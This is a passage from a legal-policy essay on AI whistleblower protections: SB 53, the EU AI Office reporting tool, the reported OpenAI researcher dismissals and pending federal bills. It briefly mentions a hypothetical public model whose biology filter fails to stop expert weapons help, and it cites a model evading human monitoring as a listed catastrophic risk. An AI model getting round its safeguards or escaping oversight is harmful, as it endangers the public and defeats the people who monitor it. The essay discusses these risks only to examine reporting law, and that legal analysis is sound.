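- A copy sent to Washington falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions.

The engineer's position is the most troubling, because a report about a broken filter is just as hazardous whoever writes it. The Legislature could fix this by exempting any report that reveals how to defeat a biological safeguard, regardless of the author's job.

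### The published summary

The Attorney General must produce an annual report, first due in January 2027, containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed since its last annual report. The office could presumably give the total, the general subjects and the number it referred elsewhere. The act doesn't require it to count the reports it hasn't reviewed yet, or to say how long a review took. It is unclear whether "anonymized" applies to the companies as well as the employees.

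Aggregating reports hides little when there are few of them. Suppose the office publishes that one report in 2026 concerned a failed biological safeguard. Only a handful of companies have teams that would notice such a failure, and each could work out whether the report was about its own model and who had probably filed it. An attacker would learn that at least one company's safeguard had a weakness. The ban on information that would compromise public safety or an employee's confidentiality should keep such a sentence out, but only if the person drafting the office's publication notices the problem.

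The office could instead use one category for all weapons-related reports and leave each case out of its published figures until the company has fixed the fault. The public would learn less about biological risks but could still see how well the office works. The office could publish how many reports it received, reviewed and closed, and how long each step typically took, without revealing anything about any model.

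### Closing the file

SB 53 doesn't specify how long the Attorney General should keep an employee's report, or when to destroy hazardous material that came with it. Officials may have good reasons to keep evidence, such as a pending lawsuit, so they can't simply delete a transcript once they have read it.

The simplest solution is to have an expert read the test log at the company, so the office never holds the transcript. If an employee has already sent the dangerous material, the office can keep one encrypted copy away from the case file, delete the others, and log everyone who opens it. When the case ends, the office could destroy that copy, unless a court or records law requires keeping it, and keep the summary and the access log. The access log matters because the act doesn't require the office to tell anyone if hazardous detail leaks, and without the log the office might not know whom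 to ask about a leak.

### A proposal for a designated office

Two LawAI researchers, writing for themselves and not for the institute, anticipated some of these problems in April 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. In comments to the experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, Bullock and Arnold (2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*) argued that handling the information properly was perhaps even more important than protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. They proposed a secure, government-run hotline or office for AI disclosures, with written procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on them.

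Bullock and Arnold thought such an office would benefit everyone involved. Companies would face less risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. Whistleblowers, who risk their careers, would have more reason to expect that someone would use what they disclosed. The state would be able to respond faster, share information with the right partners and enforce the law. They expected that without the office, no clear chain of command would exist for processing a disclosure or getting it to decision-makers, and that officials might ignore critical information as a result. They also argued that building the capacity before it is needed is valuable because nobody knows which AI risks will appear.

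Insiders seem to want something similar. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes a survey response from an anonymous employee of a frontier company, who wished for a channel where sharing information would feel "both authorized and appropriate".

The Legislature chose the existing general hotline instead, which was cheaper. Very few biological reports may ever arrive, so a full-time office might have little to do, and a central store of hazardous reports would be attractive to thieves. But California could get most of the benefit from two or three trained people in the Attorney General's office, with biosecurity experts under contract in advance. If they recorded only where each transcript was held and left the transcripts with the companies, there would be much less to steal.

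### How federal law handles secret warnings

Federal employees have long faced a similar problem, because the evidence of a danger may be secret. *Prohibited personnel practices* (5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(8)) addresses this by varying who may receive the information. It protects an employee who reasonably believes the information is evidence of wrongdoing or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

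| Kind of information | Who may receive it with protection for the employee |
|---|---|
| Unclassified, and no statute specifically forbids its disclosure | Anyone, including the press |
| Unclassified, but a statute specifically forbids its disclosure | The Special Counsel, an inspector general, an official whom the agency's head has designated, or Congress |
| Classified by an agency outside the intelligence community, and reveals no intelligence sources or methods | The same |
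| Other classified information | The same, except Congress |

The Special Counsel leads an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, and inspectors general are watchdogs inside agencies. Federal law protects the identity of people who report to either, with some exceptions, according to SIGAR, the inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction. A report about a biological risk could easily fall under one of these exceptions, since the Special Counsel may reveal the person's name when an imminent danger to public health or safety makes it necessary.

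Section 2302 doesn't apply to employees of AI companies, although at least one federal draft on AI borrows from it. Its main attraction is that a person with secret evidence can tell the public as much as is safe and take the rest to an official who is allowed to see it, instead of having to stay silent or leak it. This fits the layered report well, because a wide audience could learn that a safeguard had failed while only a designated office could receive the answers that proved it. SB 53, by contrast, protects disclosures of the summary and the technical annex to the same recipients, and doesn't require any of them to be equipped to handle either.

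Copying section 2302 word for word wouldn't restrict the disclosure of dangerous biological information, however, because most of it is not classified. The government generally classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a transcript on a company's server. Unless another statute specifically forbade its disclosure, the transcript would fall in the table's first row, and an employee could give it to a newspaper with full protection.

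The case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal, shows how this can happen. According to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the Transportation Security Administration warned its marshals in July 2003 about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas. MacLean asked a supervisor why and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". He then told a reporter. Members of Congress criticized the decision, and the agency put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story.

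The agency fired MacLean in 2006, after learning that he was the source. Its regulations barred the release of sensitive but unclassified details about marshals' deployments. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him, seven to two. It held that only a statute, not a regulation, could "specifically" prohibit a disclosure "by law". The government had warned that a ruling for MacLean would leave public safety to the personal judgment of each of the agency's 60,000 employees. The Court called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the President.

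MacLean's warning probably did more good than harm, but the ruling didn't depend on that. It would also have protected a much more dangerous disclosure if the employee reasonably believed that it revealed a danger. Section 2302 makes no exception for unclassified information that could help an attacker, unless a federal statute forbids its disclosure. A version for biology would need to add one. It could, for example, protect disclosures of technical weapons detail only when they go to a designated office, even if the material is unclassified.

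The Court worried that an agency could escape the whistleblower law by writing a rule against whistleblowing, and an AI company could do much the same by labeling embarrassing results as biohazards. The statute should therefore define what belongs in the category and give an independent expert the final say in disputes. An employee who reasonably thought a detail was harmless should keep their protection even if the expert disagrees.

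The listed recipients can fail too. MacLean got nowhere with the inspector general's office, and under a restricted route with no deadline he would have had nowhere else to go. A tester who may take an annex only to a designated office needs a second office in case the first does nothing. Protection that comes nine years after a dismissal also does little to reassure someone deciding whether to speak. Section 2302 excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, so their staff don't have even the first office and have to rely on other rules.

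### The European AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened an intake system built for AI in November 2025. AIWI called it the first in the world. The system, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models. They can report in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Staff can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. That would solve one of the tester's main problems, since a short summary is bound to prompt questions.

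*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) adds that the system uses certified encryption and restricts access inside the office. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it reports on what it has done. AIWI found that only three designated staff receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent before giving identifying information to third parties.

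SB 53 doesn't require California's Attorney General to do any of this. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says it cannot verify that the protections work in practice. The Commission's description doesn't mention biosecurity specialists or the destruction of hazardous files, and an invitation to attach documents could encourage people to send such files. A week's wait for confirmation would also be too long in an emergency.

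A Californian can use the tool, but it is a poor substitute for reporting to the Attorney General. AIWI says that people outside the EU get no European protection from retaliation, although some Americans may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if their company misled its shareholders. Pingen reported that the EU's protection would extend to reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients, and sending technical biological information to a server in Europe might also break American export rules. Anyone who uses the tool should check that they have the right form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which runs alongside it, requires a name and contact details.

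### Judging an intake office

Before sending anything hazardous, a reporter, or a lawyer calling without naming the client, can ask who at the office will read the material and where the office will store it. If the office can't answer both questions, it should get only a summary and pointers to the material.

1. Can I ask questions and get replies anonymously?
2. Who opens the first message, and who else can see it?
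3. What will that person do if a message contains technical biology?
4. Which specialist would examine the evidence, where, and does that person have ties to the company or a competitor?
5. Will you send other agencies only the summary until they name a reader and agree to store the rest securely?
6. Will you ask me before giving anyone my name?
7. Which law lets you refuse a records request for my report, and does it apply to someone in my job?
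8. When will I hear back, and whom do I call tonight if the danger is immediate?
9. What will you destroy when the case ends, and will you keep a log of everyone who saw it?

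## Contesting retaliation when the employer alleges a leak

Even if an office handles a report carefully, the employer may work out who made it. If the employer then dismisses that person, it will rarely give the warning as the reason. Someone who warns about a biological danger has usually handled sensitive material and may have broken a rule in doing so, which the employer can cite instead.

### Who has to prove what

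SB 53 splits the burden of proof between the employee and the employer. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" without the report. This requires "clear and convincing evidence", which in California means that the employer's account must be highly probable. According to LawAI, the burden also shifts to the employer when employees sue over a violation report.

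A contributing factor can be one reason among several. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical wording in the state's older whistleblower law and held that employees don't have to prove the employer's stated reason false. A tester can therefore admit to breaking a rule about files and still win if her warning contributed to the dismissal and the company cannot show that it would have dismissed her for that violation alone.

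The employee's evidence of retaliation might be a dismissal soon after the report, or messages in which managers complain about it. An anonymous reporter also has to show that the company knew or suspected who wrote the report, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't connect with them.

The employer's best evidence is a clear rule that it wrote before the dispute and has enforced against people who never complained. But it may have trouble showing that its reason for punishing the employee was independent of her report. If it searched her laptop because she warned a regulator, and found an old breach of the rules, she can argue that the breach isn't an independent reason because nobody would have looked without the report.

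In the hypothetical case, the tester warned her manager on June 2 and then wrote to the Attorney General. The office asks the company for the results of biology test 14, and three weeks later the company dismisses her for mishandling sensitive information. If she left the test log where it was, the company has little evidence for that charge. If she emailed it to a private account, the company has a real defense and could win even if her managers were furious about the warning. Much would depend on how it treated other people who sent files home. It would probably win if it had dismissed them too, but not if it had only reminded them of the policy.

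### What a successful employee can get

Before trial, a covered employee can ask a superior court for a temporary injunction, which might order the company to put them back on the payroll. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction.

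The injunction cannot stop a company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A company that alleges a leak will say that the leak is unrelated. That argument seems right if the tester sold a file to a competitor, but much less obviously so if she copied one page to attach to the report she is suing over. No court appears to have ruled on this under SB 53.

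An employee who wins can recover damages, and the court may order the company to pay the employee's reasonable lawyer's fees. This could make lawyers more willing to go up against a wealthy company for someone who has just lost a salary. SB 53 doesn't provide for fees to an employer that wins.

The government's penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI notes that the state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million each. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for that class, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The penalty for a false public statement about a biology filter could be a hundred times the penalty for retaliating against the engineer who reported the statement. LawAI thinks the fine will deter no one, though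 a lawsuit might. Deterrence then depends on dismissed employees being willing and able to sue.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The fullest recent example of a dispute over an alleged leak comes from OpenAI, though no report connects it with biology. The dispute concerns outside evaluators and whether people can still monitor advanced models, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

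Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company first said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 8 the three published a four-page letter denying this. The next day OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

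Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. He says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The three describe different reasons:

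| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following company policy. |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. |
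| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had broken. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their safety work and told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

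Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on October 29. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Someone had turned on disappearing messages in those chats. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

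The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A person leaking secrets would want them, but so would anyone who dislikes leaving old conversations on a phone. They also hurt an innocent employee, who can no longer show what the messages contained. Anyone who expects a dispute is better off keeping their correspondence, and once a lawsuit is likely, deleting it can lead to an accusation of destroying evidence.

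The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI had until November 13 to answer and doesn't appear to have published a reply. A court would ask similar questions, and also whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. No lawsuit by any of the three appears to have become public.

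In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) treat the dismissals as proof that voluntary oversight doesn't work. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with independent evaluators. The timing looks bad, but a company can sincerely want evaluators and still insist on deciding what they see. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and he may have been authorized to do so and still told METR something he shouldn't have. Or his managers may simply have disliked how frank he was. Nobody outside the company has seen the evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

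### Would SB 53 have protected them?

The three might have trouble with the first step of a claim under SB 53, even though they worked on safety. A warning to METR or Redwood Research would not be a protected disclosure, because neither is on the act's list of recipients. A post on X would not be protected either, and Bot Mutiny notes that all three had used X in September to highlight safety concerns or call for slower development. The three would need to show that warnings they gave inside OpenAI contributed to their dismissals. A warning about a model that people can no longer monitor could qualify, because evading human control is one of the catastrophic risks SB 53 lists, but the danger would have to be specific and substantial.

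If a model's design makes it harder to monitor, an employee will find it difficult to explain the danger without describing the design, which the company regards as a trade secret. A biosecurity tester will likewise find it difficult to explain a danger shown in a transcript without revealing what the transcript says. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping both kinds of evidence secret, and the employee's most convincing warning will look like a leak.

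OpenAI faced a similar accusation two years earlier. In *OpenAI #8*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz relayed an account by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers. He had also sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

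If a court believed Aschenbrenner, a statement like that would be strong evidence of a contributing factor. It would also badly weaken the employer's defense, because it implies that the alleged leak alone would have led only to a warning. Few employers will be so candid, and a tester who hears such a remark should write it down the same day, with the names of everyone in the room.

### When warning people is the job

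Employees who report problems as part of their job can have trouble claiming whistleblower protection because courts have sometimes treated such reports as ordinary work. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect government employees from discipline for statements made as part of their official duties. That ruling doesn't govern private companies, and SB 53 probably covers a tester's routine reports.

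Proving such a claim may be harder than establishing that the law covers it. A biosecurity tester might send her manager forty worrying results in a year. If the company dismisses her after the forty-first, it can say it has always welcomed her results and has promoted people who find problems. She then has to show why this one was different, for example because it threatened a release date or contradicted something an executive had just told the public. This is another reason for her to put a serious concern in a separate message.

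Testers also have more opportunities to break rules. An accountant who complains about a biology filter has probably never opened a hazardous transcript, but a tester opens them every week, takes notes on them and shows them to colleagues. A company that looks closely enough at any tester will probably find a misplaced file.

Staff who deal with outside evaluators are even more exposed, because their job is to pass information out of the company. Someone has to decide, often in a hurry, how much the evaluator needs for an honest investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, the OpenAI researchers wrote that internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". An employee who shares information under a vague instruction can easily end up in breach of a rule that a manager writes a few days later.

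The best protection is to get the instruction in writing before sharing anything, including a list of what the evaluator may see and the name of the person who can approve exceptions. If a manager approves something in a call, the employee can send a short note afterward confirming it. The note should identify the material by title without describing its contents. The employee could show it to a court, and it would also help honest managers if someone later accused them of allowing a leak.

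An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger from the evaluator should not privately send the evaluator the missing file, because SB 53 doesn't protect them for doing so. It does protect them if they tell an authorized manager or the Attorney General that the evaluator was misled, provided that the concern qualifies. The evaluator has no protection under SB 53, even, as LawAI notes, for taking part in a government investigation.

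### Equity, visas and contracts

The legal process is slow, but the costs of losing a job at an AI company begin immediately. Kokotajlo risked equity that he had already earned. A dismissed employee will usually lose unvested equity, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than several years' salary. Damages can in principle make up for this, but the two sides will argue over what the shares would have been worth and how long the employee would have stayed. Before making a report that could start a dispute, an employee should ask a lawyer to read the equity agreement, and should know the next vesting date, because a dismissal the week before it may be useful evidence.

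Visas create an even tighter deadline. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Few employers will want to sponsor someone whose last company has just accused them of mishandling secrets. Winning in court two years later won't restore the life the researcher had built in California, so a temporary injunction may help more than eventual damages. Before reporting, they should talk to both an immigration lawyer and an employment lawyer, and ask whether an order restoring their job would also preserve their status.

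The pressure can extend to a whistleblower's family. LawAI points out that SB 53, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect relatives, and that couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. An employer could not lawfully punish a tester for a protected report, but the act gives her husband no claim if that employer, or another one, declines to renew his contract.

Contractors are even easier to get rid of. A company can stop sending work to a freelance tester without accusing them of anything, and in most cases the tester cannot sue under SB 53. In a letter to OpenAI about how it treats safety concerns, the Office of Senator Schatz noted that the company's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to have strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers. The senators asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself. A supplier's employee could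 cite the code in a complaint to the supplier, but may not be able to enforce it because it is an agreement between two businesses. The code also seems to offer little help if OpenAI, rather than the supplier, wants the worker gone.

### How a lawsuit can spread the hazard

A tester who reports a danger properly can still release the dangerous details if she later sues her employer. Her complaint normally becomes public when she files it. It has to allege facts showing that she had reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and her lawyer may quote the model's answers to persuade the judge. The employer may then attach the file she allegedly mishandled, to prove how sensitive it was. Depositions, reports from opposing experts on whether her fears were reasonable, and a possible trial in open court could reveal more.

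Both sides can avoid most of this, because the case seldom depends on the biology. The complaint can describe the danger in the same general terms as the summary of her report. To decide whether the company would have dismissed her anyway, the court needs to see the company's policies and evidence of how it treated other employees. If someone must assess the transcript, the judge can appoint an independent expert to read it and report a conclusion.

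A protective order controls what the two sides do with evidence they exchange before trial. It can limit a transcript to named lawyers and experts, forbid copies, and require them to read it in one secure room. The lawyers should agree on these terms before the company hands over anything. An ordinary order may let each side keep the material on its own servers, which is fine for a customer list but much too loose for a transcript that could help someone build a weapon.

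Anything filed with the court needs separate protection. Under the California Rules of Court, a judge may seal a record only after finding an overriding interest that outweighs the public's right to see it, and a substantial probability that openness would harm that interest. The sealing must be narrow, and there must be no less restrictive way to protect the interest. The two sides cannot seal a document just by agreeing to keep it secret. A party usually files a public version with the sensitive parts removed and gives the court the full version under a temporary seal while the judge decides. If the judge refuses to seal it, the party can normally withdraw the document and look for another way to prove the point.

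A request to seal a genuinely hazardous transcript should succeed, because preventing mass casualties is about as strong an interest as anyone could offer a judge. The company may try to include its false statement about its filter, or the fact that two specialists were alarmed. The employee's lawyer should oppose that, and that part of the request should fail. Even with a seal available, it's safer never to file the transcript, because clerks and other court staff may still have access to it and the full version would sit on a system designed for ordinary disputes.

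Secrecy can also weaken the employer's case. A company that tells the judge the file was too dangerous to leave its server will find it harder to argue that the employee had no reasonable cause to believe there was a danger. It can reply that the file was commercially sensitive or contained other hazardous material, but emphasizing the biological hazard to justify the dismissal would still support the employee's original warning.

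### Pretext and genuine carelessness

An employer can easily use a rule against mishandling sensitive information as a pretext for retaliation. The rule can cover nearly everything a safety researcher works with, and the company can refuse to explain the alleged breach by saying the explanation would itself be sensitive.

A company that tests models for biological risk must be able to dismiss people for carelessness. Someone who keeps hazardous transcripts on a personal phone is dangerous even if they mean well and their warning is correct. If filing a report protected its author from any dismissal, an employee who expected to be fired over a real leak could file one the day before. The company also has good reason to cut off an employee's access within the hour, before a full investigation, if it thinks they are leaking hazardous files.

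California's rule deals with this fairly well. A company can dismiss a careless whistleblower, but it must prove that it would have done so for the carelessness alone. The high standard of proof is reasonable because the company wrote the policy, ran the investigation and holds nearly all the records. An honest employer will sometimes lose because it kept poor records. But it can easily keep better ones, while an employee can't create the company's records after the fact.

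The severity of the employer's response is often evidence of its motive. Removing a tester's access to hazardous files protects the public immediately, and the company can do it without dismissing her. Dismissal adds much less protection, so the company needs a better explanation for it, especially if she copied only what a lawyer or official had asked to see.

Before dismissing an employee who has recently raised a safety concern, a company could make its accusation more believable by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review the evidence. It could also give the employee a written reason that names the rule, the date and the document without repeating hazardous details. OpenAI may have good reasons for not telling the public what the three researchers shared, but those reasons don't explain why Korbak, by his account, had to leave without a written explanation of what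 he had done wrong.

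## Judging the proposed federal laws

If a company ends a tester's contract after she warns of a biological risk, her rights depend on which state's law governs the contract and whether that law counts her as an employee. Several bills in Congress would change this, but none had become law as of December 5, 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire. Sponsors often reuse a bill's wording when they try again, so it is still useful to know what each one would do.

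A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A freelance tester for a large developer in California finds that one of its public models gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that the filter meant to prevent this often fails. She tells a manager, who does nothing for three weeks. She then writes to a federal agency and to a member of Congress, and the company ends her contract. As far as she knows, the company has made no false statement. SB 53 probably gives her no claim, because it protects employees and she is a freelancer.

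### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, Democratic Senator Chris Coons and four colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Congress.wiki's unofficial tracking page for the bill recorded no progress after May 15. According to LawAI, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

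The bill would cover the freelance tester. The U.S. Senate text protects current and former employees and independent contractors, and its definition of an employer includes anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no computing threshold and doesn't require the person to work on safety, so it would also cover an engineer who happened to find the broken filter, or a biologist at a company that makes only specialized biological design tools. SB 53 may not cover such a company.

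Scientists at outside evaluation firms would have weaker protection. If a developer hires a firm and the firm pays its own staff, the developer is not their employer under this definition. The bill would stop the firm from dismissing a scientist who reports a danger, but would not clearly stop the developer from ending the firm's contract. AIWI lists contracted evaluators among the witnesses the bill could leave unprotected.

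One of the two kinds of problem people could report is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. This definition would protect an employee who warns that a model's weights are poorly guarded, even if nobody has stolen them. It might not protect someone who reports that a biology filter is off, since a user who gets past a filter has not acquired the AI itself.

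The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond "appropriately" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety. LawAI considers the protection for reporting such dangers the most important part of the bill. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and does not exclude help that is already available in public sources.

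Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the courts have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A developer would dispute the likelihood, arguing that nobody gets hurt unless a malicious stranger finds and uses the weakness. The tester's best answer is that the model is already public and that she counted how often the filter failed.

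The bill's wording covers a failure to respond to a danger, but not the danger itself. After three weeks of silence, the tester can easily say that the company has failed to respond. But the company had not yet had a chance to respond when she first told her manager, so an employer could argue that her first warning was not about an AI violation, even though it was the warning most likely to prevent harm. A court might well reject such a literal reading, but Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger as well as the failure. The bill also doesn't specify whether a tester's routine reports count.

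The other half of the definition covers only federal law. If a company lies about its filter and so breaks SB 53, an employee who reports the lie would have to show that it also broke a federal law or amounted to a poor response to a danger. AIWI identifies this gap too.

Whistleblowers would be protected when they report to the U.S. Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The text doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones, so California's Attorney General would probably count. Reports to supervisors and to colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem would also be protected, but reports to journalists would not.

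### Deadlines and remedies

Under S. 1792, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, following the procedures of an existing whistleblower law for aviation workers. That law allows 90 days to file, and the bill does not change this deadline. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

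The bill also gives workers much longer to sue than to file the complaint, either six years from the retaliation or three years from when they learned the key facts. These limits could mislead people, because a worker can sue only after filing the complaint. Someone who relies on the six-year limit may miss the complaint deadline and lose the claim.

The aviation law splits the burden of proof between worker and employer much as SB 53 does. S. 1792 applies that split to complaints to the Labor Department but doesn't specify the burden of proof in court, an omission that employers' lawyers would surely exploit.

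The 180-day wait to reach a court is also too long for a foreign researcher who has 60 days to find another sponsor. The department can order reinstatement earlier if its investigators work fast enough. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a judge for a temporary injunction right away, and nothing in S. 1792 would remove that option, so a covered employee in California could use both laws.

A worker who wins would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' fees. Doubling the lost pay could help a highly paid engineer a great deal, but it would do little for a freelancer with two weeks left on her contract, who would have to rely on other damages. The bill also does not settle whether lost equity counts as back pay, and equity may be the larger part of the dispute at an AI company.

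No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) presents the bill as a response to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from going to the government. The bill would have stopped OpenAI from using its 2024 exit agreement against someone who reported a danger to Congress, but it would not have protected that person for criticizing the company in a newspaper.

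### The case for S. 1792 and the objections

Support for the bill is broad. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a law firm's summary, reports that in June 2025 more than 20 public interest organizations urged Congress to pass it. The National Whistleblower Center argues that workers who see serious problems with AI should not have to risk their careers or finances to report them. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says that workers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only to act in good faith. That slightly overstates the protection, because the bill requires a reasonable belief.

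Critics could reasonably object to the bill's breadth. It defines artificial intelligence to include almost any software that learns from data, and employers to include almost any business. A shop that used a forecasting tool could face a federal complaint over whether it responded "appropriately" to a danger. Jurors with no scientific training might have to judge whether a tester reasonably thought a laboratory's response to a biological result was inadequate, and each side would be tempted to show them the evidence.

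Vagueness is a problem in rival proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, objects that the blueprint's whistleblower provision depends on an undefined "severe risk". S. 1792 at least uses wording that courts have interpreted for decades. A narrower definition of employer would answer much of the objection about shops, but a numerical threshold like SB 53's would mainly give companies another point to dispute.

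*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), concludes that the bill already does most of what a strong law should. It proposes amendments in five areas: what people can report, who is protected, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

### The defense bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly the same text as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for extending protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers them.

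The Senate does not appear to have voted on SA 6115. That would not be unusual, because senators file hundreds of amendments to the defense bill and most never get a vote. Negotiators can still add provisions to the final version, but the amendment protects no one unless its provisions become law. An employee who hears that "the defense bill protects AI whistleblowers" would need to check that the section is in the signed act.

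### Section 113 and the missing danger clause

On June 4, 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a much larger proposal by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its section 113 copies S. 1792's rules on workers, recipients, complaints, remedies and waivers almost word for word.

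The draft narrows what people can report by dropping security vulnerabilities and defining an AI violation as a breach of federal law, with no mention of dangers. However, it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), the whistleblower law for federal employees. Paragraph (8) covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Paragraph (9) mostly covers people who file complaints, testify or refuse to break the law.

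The reference may therefore restore the missing protection. "Any other" implies that something besides AI violations counts. The phrase would also seem to have no effect if it applied only to federal employees. Section 113 uses the general legal definition of a "person", which covers companies and individuals but not the government, so a federal agency would not be an employer under it.

A company would have good arguments too. Paragraph (8) concerns disclosures by federal employees and applicants, so a private tester's letter is not literally a disclosure under it. The paragraph also covers gross mismanagement, whether or not AI is involved. If section 113 imported all of it, workers in almost any industry could claim protection for complaining about a badly run office, and a judge may doubt that Congress would make so large a change in half a sentence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from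 Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 113 as protecting people for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers.

A court would probably try to give the reference some effect, most sensibly by protecting reports of dangers connected with AI. But this is a guess about unusual drafting, and the tester should not risk her livelihood on it. The sponsors could remove the doubt by copying the danger clause from S. 1792.

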